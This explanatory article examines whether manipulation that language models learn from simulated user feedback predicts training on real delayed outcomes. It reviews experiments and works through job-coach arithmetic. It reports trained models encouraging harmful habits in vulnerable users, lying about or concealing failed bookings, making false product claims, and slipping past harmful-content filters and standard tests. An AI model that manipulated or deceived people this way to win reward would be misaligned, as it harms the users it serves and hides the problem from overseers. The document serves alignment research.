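# Whether manipulation found with simulated feedback predicts training on real delayed outcomes

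## What it means for a model to steer people towards a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more common. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it to shape how a model answers once the model has learned to produce text. In much of this training, the score comes from people or from software that imitates their judgements. A model can then get a higher score by giving better answers or by influencing the people its score depends on.

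Researchers have mostly studied such influence with simulated users, which are language models prompted to play a person and give the feedback that person might give. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on this feedback can learn to manipulate. Other researchers propose rewarding models for what later happens to people, such as whether a student passes an exam. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on outcomes in real people's lives weeks or months later, so predictions about such training rest on indirect evidence.

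### How the training works

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains the basic loop with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step it reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random. Turning the heater on in a cold room earns more reward than turning it off, so over many rounds the thermostat learns to do that. The rule that links each temperature to an action is called the policy.

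In a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature and the whole response takes the place of the switch. The policy is the model's current way of choosing responses. It is probabilistic, so the same prompt can produce different responses, and training makes use of this variation. The algorithm samples responses, obtains a reward for each, and changes the model's internal numbers. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the standard method, the policy gradient, uses the same calculation as ordinary training on text, except that each generated response counts in proportion to its reward. The algorithm doesn't use any information about why a response scored well, and it can't reinforce a response that the model never generates, even one that would have received a high reward.

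Lambert describes three stages in the usual recipe for learning from human feedback. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then collect people's comparisons between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they run reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores, with one score for each complete response. To avoid spoiling an already capable model, they subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty.

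### Ratings given at once and outcomes recorded later

People who rate a response at the end of a conversation judge it before its consequences have happened. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls this "human prejudgement" and contrasts it with grounded rewards, which come from the effects of an action on the world. Its examples include exam results for a language tutor, and heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. People can still supply a grounded reward, for example by reporting whether a cake was good after eating it, rather than predicting this from the recipe. Outcome-based training is training that uses grounded rewards, and the measurement window is the time between the model's output and the recording of the outcome.

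*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of delaying the judgement, using a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products while the simulated customer could not. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' true utility (whether the purchase met their requirement, and at what price) fell below zero. In one case the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer had asked for. When the simulated customers learned how the purchase had turned out before they rated the chatbot, satisfaction and utility rose together.

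Liang and colleagues argue that an immediate rating contains a forecast of the outcome, which the model's own words can inflate. Rating in hindsight removes the forecast, but the model's words can still affect the reward, because the conversation influences what the person does next and that affects the outcome. Their experiment also simulated the outcomes, to avoid the "material and ethical difficulties" of exposing real people to real consequences. Buyers discover a false claim about a screen when they open the box, but advice that changes which job someone takes, or what they regard as a good job, may never be exposed in that way.

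### Helping, steering and manipulation

In an invented example, an assistant coaches job seekers by chat. Six months later, a survey asks each user whether they are in suitable work. The model gets a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for anything else. Half of the users say yes if the assistant does not steer them. About 2% of users are easily led, and 70% of these say yes if the assistant persuades them to settle for the first offer they get. The 2% echoes the share of vulnerable users in one experiment by Williams and colleagues.

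The assistant helps when, for example, it points out that a bookkeeper's CV leaves out a qualification employers look for. She adds the qualification, gets more interviews and takes a job she wanted, and the reward goes up because she is better off.

Steering means influencing a person so that the measured reward rises, whether or not the person is better served. Suppose an assistant is rewarded when users say, six months later, that they have a job. People still on a retraining course at that point tend to answer no, so training favours conversations that start with vacancies that fill quickly and leave the course the user asked about until last. Everything the assistant tells the user is true. The reward rises whether a quick job suits the user or keeps them from a career, and either may happen.

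Manipulation is steering that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement. Here the assistant gets an anxious man to sign by telling him, without grounds, that second offers almost never come, and by bringing up his rent whenever he hesitates.

Definitions in the literature draw the boundary in similar places. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine and reject. It also separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. By this account, manipulation always violates the person's capacity to reason, but it leads to a bad outcome only if it succeeds and the resulting change is against the person's interests. The assistant has therefore manipulated the man who signs even if he turns out to like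 the job.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, put more weight on covertness, meaning how far a person is unaware of the way a system is trying to change them. Someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded rather than manipulated. They also caution against treating all deliberate influence as manipulation, since a system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises is useful only if it changes the student's beliefs. Steering therefore needs its own name, because it covers cases in which nobody lies and the person may benefit, but the reward would have risen just as much if they had not benefited.

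The survey in the example cannot distinguish these cases. If 200 of 10,000 users are easily led and the model steers only those 200, the steering might raise the number of them who say yes from 100 to 140. The extra 40 may include people for whom a steady job was better than another month of searching and people who would have found something much better by waiting, but each of them adds the same 1 to the reward.

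### Four questions about steering

Whether a model ends up steering people depends on several things that are easy to run together.

- Does steering raise the measured reward?
- Will the model ever try it during training?
- Can the training process pick up that it worked?
- Would anyone notice?

The gain from steering is the expected reward when the model steers minus the expected reward when it does not. For an easily led job seeker, it is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Averaged over all users, it is only 0.004, which raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.4%. Under Carroll and colleagues' similar definition, an incentive exists wherever a behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training. The gain depends on what the survey measures and on how far people can be swayed. If nothing the assistant wrote could change which offers people accept, trying to persuade them to settle would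 not increase its reward.

The policy has to produce some steering through exploration before the algorithm can reinforce it. Language models learn from text that contains a good deal of human manipulation, including in novels, which makes this easier, and in the experiments by Williams and colleagues ordinary random sampling was enough. Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often a model attempts manipulation and how well it works, in studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

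Even when the model has tried a response that raised the reward, the effect has to be detectable in the data. Half of the job seekers would say yes without being pushed, so a yes after a pushy conversation is weak evidence that pushing helped. The reward also arrives months later, after the person has exchanged many messages with the assistant and done a great deal without it.

People outside the training loop have to notice the manipulation. The company running the job coach would see its success rate rise by 0.4 percentage points, which looks like a small improvement. Routine safety tests may not help much either, because the standard evaluations that Williams and colleagues ran often missed the manipulation their models had learned.

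### Why "harder to learn" does not mean "no incentive"

Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may have an incentive and not act on it. The data may be too limited, the training may be too short, or the process may settle on another behaviour that is good enough, but the payoff stays the same in each case.

In the job example, suppose steering is a single yes-or-no choice and the model steers an easily led user with probability p. The expected reward from that user is 0.50 + 0.20p, so steering adds 0.20 to the reward whatever the value of p. But if training adjusts the log-odds of steering, the average push towards more steering at each step is proportional to p × (1 − p) × 0.20. This is 0.05 at p = 0.5, about 0.0002 (250 times weaker) at p = 0.001, and zero at p = 0.

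The penalty for drifting from the starting model also affects where training ends up. Under the penalised objective that Lambert describes, the best policy in this simplified choice multiplies the starting odds of steering by e raised to the power 0.20/β, where β is the penalty weight. Suppose the starting model steers 0.1% of easily led users. The best policy steers about 0.7% of them with β at 0.1, and about 96% with β at 0.02. Developers who picked the larger value might conclude that their reward was safe, even though it still favoured steering and only the penalty kept the rate low.

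Other changes affect the payoff but not the learning. For example, the survey could ask whether the job matches the occupation and pay that the person named at the start. People who settled for the first offer might then count as failures more often, and the 0.20 payoff could shrink or turn negative, although the model would be just as free to try pushing them. Having a team read a sample of transcripts changes the chance of detection, but it doesn't affect the payoff or the learning until somebody acts on what the team finds.

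A feature of real training that makes steering rare or slow to appear therefore protects less than one that stops steering from earning more reward. More data, a longer run or a starting model that already sometimes pushes first offers could undo the first kind of protection.

### Five differences between simulated and real training

A simulator can also include long delays. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) simulates a produce wholesaler over 90 days and grades it once, at the end. Customers who get short deliveries respond weeks later by ordering less, so the buyer's mistakes take time to show. But the researchers can restart the business from any morning and try a different decision, and they used archived mornings in this way to train a model. They couldn't do the same with six months of a real job seeker's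 life. The table lists how training on real delayed outcomes differs from the usual experiment with simulated users.

| Difference | Simulated users | Real delayed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Feedback arrives during or just after the conversation | The outcome arrives weeks or months later |
| Noisy and sparse results | Every conversation can receive a score, from a user whose prompt the researchers wrote | Many people never report back, and luck and circumstances affect those who do |
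| Tracing a result to its cause | Conversations are short, and researchers can rerun them with one message changed | One result follows many messages and many events outside the chat, and it happens once |
| Experimentation on people | The model can try thousands of responses, harmful ones included, with nobody at risk | Each trial involves a person, which limits how many and which responses developers can test |
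| Ethics review | No person bears the consequences of a harmful response | Reviewers may restrict or refuse a study that exposes people to harm |

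## What the experiments with simulated users found and assumed

Much of the concern about steering rests on experiments by Williams and colleagues. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, to win approval from simulated users. How far their results apply to real delayed outcomes depends on what the simulated users rewarded, how soon they did so and how much they resembled people.

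### The four settings and the training loop

The team built four kinds of conversation and divided them into 28 sub-environments, such as therapy chats about gambling or theft. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so no training run had to repeat one.

| Setting | Sub-environments | Turns | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
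| Therapy chat | 12 | 1 | Some users wanted approval for a harmful habit, others wanted to hear that they should stop | To encourage the habit in users who rewarded it |
| Booking help | 4 | 2 | Users disliked errors, and the booking tool always failed out of their sight | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 8 | 2 | Users rated by how they felt, and enjoyed the harmful action if they took it | To leave out the risks, so that more users took the action |
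| Political questions | 4 | 1 | Users preferred answers that matched their ideology | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In each round of training, the current model held thousands of conversations, and the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations became thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth became thumbs-down examples. The model trained once on these examples, and the next round began with the updated model. The team repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

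The training step used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single answers marked good or bad. Companies receive this kind of feedback when users give a thumbs up or thumbs down. Many similar methods need two answers to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better.

For each answer, KTO calculates r, the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a reference copy. It compares r with z, an estimate of how far the model has drifted from that copy on average. KTO trains the model to increase σ(β(r − z)) for a thumbs-up answer and σ(β(z − r)) for a thumbs-down answer, where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how quickly the curve flattens. This makes thumbs-up answers more likely and thumbs-down answers less likely, and the updates shrink once an answer's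 probability has changed a lot.

The results don't seem to depend on using KTO. In early trials, a simpler method that trained only on the best conversations led to similar behaviour, but more slowly and less reliably.

### What the models learned

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. This surprised the team, because the starting model behaved well in nearly all the settings. In one therapy chat, a simulated pharmacist with a scratch-card addiction wondered about taking medicine from her pharmacy to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing. In the booking setting, the model sometimes asked for more details as if the booking had not failed, and sometimes raised doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

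In those runs, every user was gameable, meaning that harmful or misleading replies could get positive feedback from them. The team considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth, so they reran the therapy setting with a mix of gameable and other users. The chatbot's notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot encouraged harmful habits in them about as much as when the share was larger, and it still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

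The team repeated the four settings with Google's Gemma-2 models, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour again rose significantly. They had tuned the training less carefully for these models, so they regard the results as a lower bound. Some harmful behaviour also carried over between settings. A model trained only on advice about risky actions also lied consistently about bookings.

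Adding safety data helped little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples. Williams and colleagues also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This reduced the harm in some settings, but in a post about the work, they describe two ways it failed. In therapy and politics, the model became harmful even though the filter caught most of the harmful replies. Among the replies that passed, the slightly worse ones earned higher ratings, and the model extrapolated from that difference. By the end of the therapy runs, the filter was rejecting almost every conversation.

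In the booking and risky-advice scenarios, the filter often failed to flag subtle pressure as harmful, even though the team had told it that users could not see the booking tool and that hiding errors was deceptive. The model stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage users from making them. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, Carroll gives the example of the model warning a film-festival customer that subtitles can be tiring. A customer who was falsely told that tickets were booked would find out when looking for them, but might never question the advice about subtitles.

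Two standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language often missed these changes. Even models trained with only gameable users often scored about the same as the starting model, and with 2% gameable users the difference disappeared. The test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Adding safety data to the training improved some scores while the therapy model remained harmful, so a developer relying on those tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

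The team also asked trained therapy models to write out their reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, the models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. Training had never involved written reasoning, so rewarding the replies had apparently affected the reasoning as well.

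### What the set-up assumed

In the main experiments, ratings were immediate, conversations lasted one or two turns, and the team could run as many repetitions as it wanted. If a trick worked, the rating rose at once, and little else could explain the change. The team then kept the version of the model with the highest ratings.

The ratings were much more precise than any real person's would be. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the simulator gave each, instead of sampling just one. If the simulator put 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, for example, the reply scored 7.4. Small improvements therefore changed the score without the randomness of a single sample. A real user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a single sample, and many users never give one. The team had tried asking the simulator for occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings directly, but language models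 followed that instruction badly.

The team also wrote the feedback rules. For therapy about overspending, they instructed gameable users to want the chatbot to approve of overspending. In both the therapy and risky-advice settings, the simulator's instructions said that users hated replies that refused to engage, so a cautious refusal was likely to score badly. The booking assistant's instructions said that users could not see errors and would not know about one unless it told them, which made deception easy. Williams and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic that harmful actions led to better ratings later in the conversation.

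When an audience member asked how the team identified gameable users, Carroll replied that they had made the users gameable themselves, through the character traits they assigned. The team had therefore built in the reward for steering these users, and the experiments tested whether training would find it and whether anyone would notice. They didn't measure how many real people would reward the same behaviour. The paper claims only that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and makes no claim about how often it would.

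The team also tried conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't rise significantly above its level with one or two steps. The team attributes both results to the training method and expects manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. The trials don't settle whether it will, because unstable training can fail to find a strategy that earns more reward. They also differed greatly from training on delayed outcomes. Each reply still received its own rating, and a conversation's score combined those ratings, whereas a job coach trained on outcomes would get a single result months after the last message.

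### Is a small minority enough?

Williams and colleagues accept that most people wouldn't give the kind of feedback they simulated. They argue that even if only a small fraction of real users reward harmful behaviour, training can teach the model to identify those users and treat everyone else well. They ran no experiment with real users, citing cost and ethics, and point instead to work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters.

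In their post, Williams and colleagues add that the number of gameable conversations probably matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training text. The argument is strong for a chatbot with a million rated conversations, since 2% of them is 20,000. It is weaker for the job coach from the previous section, which would get only 200 survey results from easily led people.

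The model also has to tell these people apart. The team tested this with half of the therapy users gameable, changing what gave them away:

- With gameable users who liked red and the others blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it did when the notes called users gullible.
- With no notes and only faint hints in the user's message, it struggled after one turn but had no trouble after two.
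- With identical opening messages, it had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

The colour result shows that the cue can be arbitrary, so deleting words such as "gullible" from a user's profile would offer little protection. But the cue in that experiment was perfectly reliable. The mistakes matter in the results with identical openings, which are closer to a service that has no notes about its users.

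In the job example, pushing an easily led user raises the chance of a yes by 20 percentage points. Suppose pushing anyone else lowers it by 5 points. If half of 1,000 users are easily led, a coach that pushes 75% of them and 20% of the others gains 75 expected yeses and loses 5. If only 2% are easily led, the same coach pushes 15 of the 20 easily led users and 196 of the other 980, so it gains 3 expected yeses and loses 9.8. Pushing at those rates would then lower the reward, and training would discourage it.

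If q is the chance that a given user is easily led, steering yields a net gain only when 0.20q is greater than 0.05(1 − q), or when q exceeds 20%. If 2% of users are easily led, the model would need a cue about 12 times as common among them as among others. The pattern of mistakes in the experiment corresponds to a cue only 3.75 times as common. A model could push only in the clearest cases, and Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the mix of users. Notes built up over months could also supply much better cues. Still, the defence works best when the model can reliably recognise vulnerable people or loses nothing by pushing everyone else.

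In the booking setting, the model didn't need to identify particular users, because no user could see that the booking had failed. The minority argument is therefore unnecessary, although the result still depends on users giving their rating before they discover the failure.

Delayed feedback also changes which users are gameable. Williams and colleagues give four reasons why real feedback might reward harm: people like to hear agreement, they approve of things that hurt them later, they don't see everything the chatbot does, and a few may deliberately reward bad behaviour. Measuring the outcome later weakens some of these reasons. A customer who arrives without a ticket knows that the booking failed, much as Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers learned how their purchases turned out. A clinic that rewarded its chatbot when patients had stopped smoking would penalise the harmful encouragement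 that earned high ratings in the therapy experiment.

The minority that matters for outcome-based training is people whose later results improve when the model manipulates them. It might include some job seekers who settle for a first offer, or customers whom a chatbot talks out of a purchase, if the company counts only complaints. The therapy experiment doesn't show how large this group would be, because people who reward bad advice immediately may have worse outcomes later.

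### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a set-up in which the reward depended less on hand-written weaknesses. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different profiles. For each product, candidate or news story, each member of the audience chose between two messages. One training method taught the model to imitate the messages the majority preferred, and another also taught it to predict the audience's written comments.

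A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for false claims, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

The reported percentage increases are large partly because the starting rates were low. Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts, which is the widely quoted 188.6% increase. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose by up to 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about five more pitches per thousand. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, from 7.78% to 5.53% with the method that also used comments. These changes are far smaller than those in some of the therapy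 runs, where the model shifted almost completely to harmful advice. This suggests that much of the effect in the therapy runs came from the rules about what gameable users wanted.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales texts, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). The skill of appealing to a simulated audience therefore carried over to real readers, at least when they were asked which text would make them more likely to buy. It is much less clear that deception explained the gain. Misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of this model's pitches, or about three more per thousand, while people chose the trained model's text about 62 more times per thousand than an even split would give. Unless the automatic check missed most of the exaggeration, nearly all of the gain came from other changes in the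 writing.

Nobody in this experiment had to live with what they bought, so no false claim could come back as a return or a complaint.

### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail tasks, using the same customer-service assistant. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, its ratings and the assistant's success rate matched the results with people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. GPT-4o-mini, which simulated the audience in El and Zou's experiments and the users in the risky-advice setting, scored 72.1.

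The simulators included more information in their messages than people did. Only 1% of messages from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, were short, compared with 29% of people's messages, and simulators tended to supply their details all at once. In a therapy or job-coaching experiment, this would make vulnerable people too easy to recognise after one message, so experiments with short conversations would exaggerate how quickly a model learns to target them. A real service that remembers earlier conversations could make up for some of the information that people leave out.

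People also complained more than simulated users did. Some accused the assistant of being ridiculous, while simulators tended to change course politely. GPT-4o, playing the user, politely changed course in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. If real users react badly to pressure, a simulation overstates the benefit of steering them and leaves out the complaints that might alert a developer.

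The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people but as many as 77.8% with some simulators. Lying can hide a failure, so a simulation in which the assistant fails less often than it does with people could underestimate how often lying would be rewarded. The booking experiments could overestimate it, because the tool failed every time.

Simulators also gave higher ratings than people did. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate the same conversations as people, it overestimated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. Uniformly higher ratings wouldn't change the kind of training that Williams and colleagues used, which selects the best and worst conversations, because adding one point to every rating leaves their order the same. The difference would matter if simulators were especially generous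 or harsh toward flattering or deceptive replies, but the study didn't test for that.

The simulated users were also more alike than real people are. If they all respond to a trick in the same way, a model can learn it faster than it would from a more varied group. But simulated users may lack weaknesses that real people have, such as loneliness at a particular time of year or trust in a brand, so a simulation can miss some forms of manipulation.

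The benchmark used in the study automatically checks whether the assistant left the company's database in the expected state. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that this check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Training on outcomes taken from a company's records can therefore leave room for steering even when the records are accurate, because they may not capture what the person wanted.

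All these directions are inferences from ordinary customer service. The participants were paid to play customers, nearly all in English, and the researchers didn't expose them to manipulation. The study didn't measure how differently simulated and real anxious job seekers respond to pressure.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with the same scoring method and varied only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, as in most such research. Another had extra training on the human side of real chatbot conversations. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time.

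People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which was no detectable difference. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time. The role-play-trained assistant's score with its own simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but it reached only 72.9 with the more realistic simulator. Using a larger model to play the user didn't significantly improve the assistant, and giving the role-player varied personalities closed only part of the gap.

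In this study, the simulated users shaped the conversations the assistant practised on, but separate models rated them. The study measured helpfulness rather than manipulation. Even so, it shows that an assistant can adapt to the quirks of a simulated user without doing any better with real people. El and Zou's sales texts did appeal to real readers, so how well such training transfers to people varies by task.

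A model that has learned to manipulate a role-played therapy patient may therefore be less effective at manipulating a real one, so the tricks seen in the simulated experiments are a poor guide to what would work on people. This is less reassuring about a model trained on real people's outcomes, because its training would reinforce whatever worked on them, including methods that no simulated user would have rewarded.

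## Long delays between advice and outcome

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated users rated each reply immediately. The company running the hypothetical job coach has to wait six months to learn whether a user found suitable work. This delay slows the learning of both helpful and manipulative behaviour. It can also change which behaviour gets the most reward, because some of the harm from bad advice takes time to appear. But few developers will want to wait, and the shortcuts they take can lead training to reward manipulation again.

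### Slower learning with the same incentive

Suppose the company trains the coach in rounds, updating the model with one group of users' results before the next group starts. A six-month measurement window allows two rounds a year. In the simulated experiments, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. If the coach learned as much from each round, similar behaviour could take four rounds, or two years, to appear. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains on users' responses in cycles of about five hours, so it could complete almost 900 cycles before the company got the coach's first results.

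The company could instead start a new group every month. If the first group started in January, results would arrive every month from July. The groups from January to June would all have talked to the original model, so the first six updates would all be based on its behaviour. If the July update made the coach slightly pushier, the company would find out the following January whether the extra pushing had worked. Overlapping groups supply six times as much data, but each cycle of trying something, seeing the result and doing more of it still takes six months.

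Data from an older model also poorly represent how the current one behaves. A standard correction weights each old conversation by how many times more likely the new model is to produce it than the old one was. If the old model pressured users in 1% of conversations and the new one does so in 10%, each old conversation with pressure counts about ten times. Results from a few people, including any due to luck, can then dominate the training update.

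None of this changes whether pushing increases reward. Neither does discounting, a common practice in reinforcement learning that multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. If γ is 0.9 per month, a yes after six months counts as 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The gain in reward from steering an easily led user is then 0.53 × 0.70 − 0.53 × 0.50, or about 0.106. For a delay of T months, the gain is γᵀ × 0.20, which is positive for any γ above zero.

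The smaller reward does matter when training also penalises drift from the starting model. With the earlier penalty weight of 0.02 and a starting model that steers 0.1% of easily led users, the best policy steers about 96% of them without discounting and about 17% with it. If the company mistook this drop for a solution and later reduced the penalty in proportion to the discounted rewards, the figure would return to 96%.

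Discounting can even favour steering over careful coaching when the two produce results at different times. Suppose the coach receives a reward of 1 on the day a user starts suitable work. Careful coaching gets 75% of users there after six months, and steering gets 70% there after one month. Without discounting, careful coaching earns more reward. With γ at 0.98 per month, careful coaching is worth about 0.66 and steering about 0.69. Surveying everyone on the same date avoids this problem.

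### When harm has time to surface

Suppose the company waits two years before surveying users. At six months, 70% of the easily led users it pushed were in suitable work, compared with 50% of those it left alone. By two years, some of the pushed users have left or lost jobs that suited them badly, and the figures are 40% and 50%. The difference has gone from +0.20 to −0.10, so training on the later survey would discourage the pushing that training on the earlier survey rewards. The 40% is an assumption, and if enough people stayed in their first job, training on the two-year survey would still reward pushing.

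Adding the later survey to the earlier one may not remove the incentive to push. If each counts for half of the reward, pushing still gains 0.10 from the first survey and loses only 0.05 from the second. Pushing would lower the total reward only if the two-year survey had more than two-thirds of the weight. Discounting makes that harder to achieve because it reduces the weight of the later result.

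*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how the incentive to influence people depends on the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. It extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning so that a person's way of judging the system can change, partly because of what the system does. In this analysis, a longer horizon can either remove or create an incentive to influence people.

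Some influence takes many steps, and a system can't practise it in training if the horizon is too short. A coach has little chance to lower a user's expectations gradually if they talk only once, but it has 26 chances if they talk every week for six months.

Influence may also lower reward at first and raise it later. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and gives it −100, but it makes him a believer, and he gives each later one +100. The total is −100 after one step, zero after two and positive from the third onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified case in which nothing happens by chance and the change in the person is permanent. If influence raises the average reward per step in the long run, then over a long enough horizon the best strategy always includes it, because the initial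 loss happens once and the gains keep adding up.

Clickbait, by contrast, is rewarded only over a short horizon, because a misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons, and the paper describes the test as successful. It also warns that a longer horizon might reward a system for encouraging addictive use, which takes time to develop. This risk is hypothetical, and the paper leaves open whether existing recommendation systems have learned such behaviour.

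The same influence can earn more than doing nothing over medium horizons but less over shorter and longer ones. In another worked example, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing the person earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. Influence earns more in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A company that switched from a one-month survey to a six-month one for safety could therefore move into the range where influence earns more.

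Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argued in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that long-horizon training gives a recommender system a direct incentive to shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Their experiments used simulated users. In their paper on defining manipulation, Carroll and colleagues added that such long-term influence would probably be harder to detect and measure than short-term influence, and might go unnoticed without dedicated monitoring.

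### Judging advice with hindsight

The case for delaying ratings is strongest where a model gains by making false promises. Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot that did this. In their hindsight version, the customer decides what to buy, a separate language model simulates what happens next without using the chatbot's words, and the customer sees the result before rating the chatbot.

The chatbot therefore can't improve its rating by making a product sound better than it is. This is still true if the simulation contains mistakes, as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot said.

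In their experiments, true utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. After training on immediate ratings, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, averaged 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and −0.71 for utility, so at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. After training with hindsight, average satisfaction was only 0.41, but average utility was +0.18. Utility was still +0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately than the larger model used in the main experiment. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed a similar pattern.

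The team then asked 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, both trained on simulated feedback. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and their choices gave a regret rate.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
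| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People in the study could barely tell the chatbots apart until they learned the outcome. But they learned it during the same session, and the product was invented. They bought it to meet a requirement the researchers gave them, chose from prepared questions and saw prepared answers. The consequences were simulated in the study as well as in the training, so the results show the value of information about an outcome, and a six-month wait helps only if it brings the same sort of information.

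Liang and colleagues also show mathematically that the gap between the judgement and a person's true long-term utility shrinks exponentially as the window grows. The window needs to be longer when more of the value comes late. Suppose a job is worth between 0 and 1 to someone each month, and each month counts 5% less than the one before. After six months, up to 74% of the total possible value still lies ahead, and after two years up to 29% does.

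The job coach case has a more serious difficulty. If months of advice have changed what a person regards as suitable work, that person will judge the outcome in hindsight by the changed standard.

Carroll and colleagues object to retrospective judgement for this reason. In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries works better than reminding her of them. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, so she gives a high final rating. A later rating wouldn't reveal the problem, but a blood test might. They compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person's preferences should count, and find that each one either can reward unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing.

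### Early signals in place of later outcomes

Some outcomes take too long for repeated training to be practical. *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, gives the example of a model meant to maximise a company's profit over a year. Training it on actual profit would mean waiting a year before each reward and repeating this many times. The company could instead reward early behaviour that it judges likely to lead to profit, but the model might then learn to do well in the company's assessments rather than to maximise profit.

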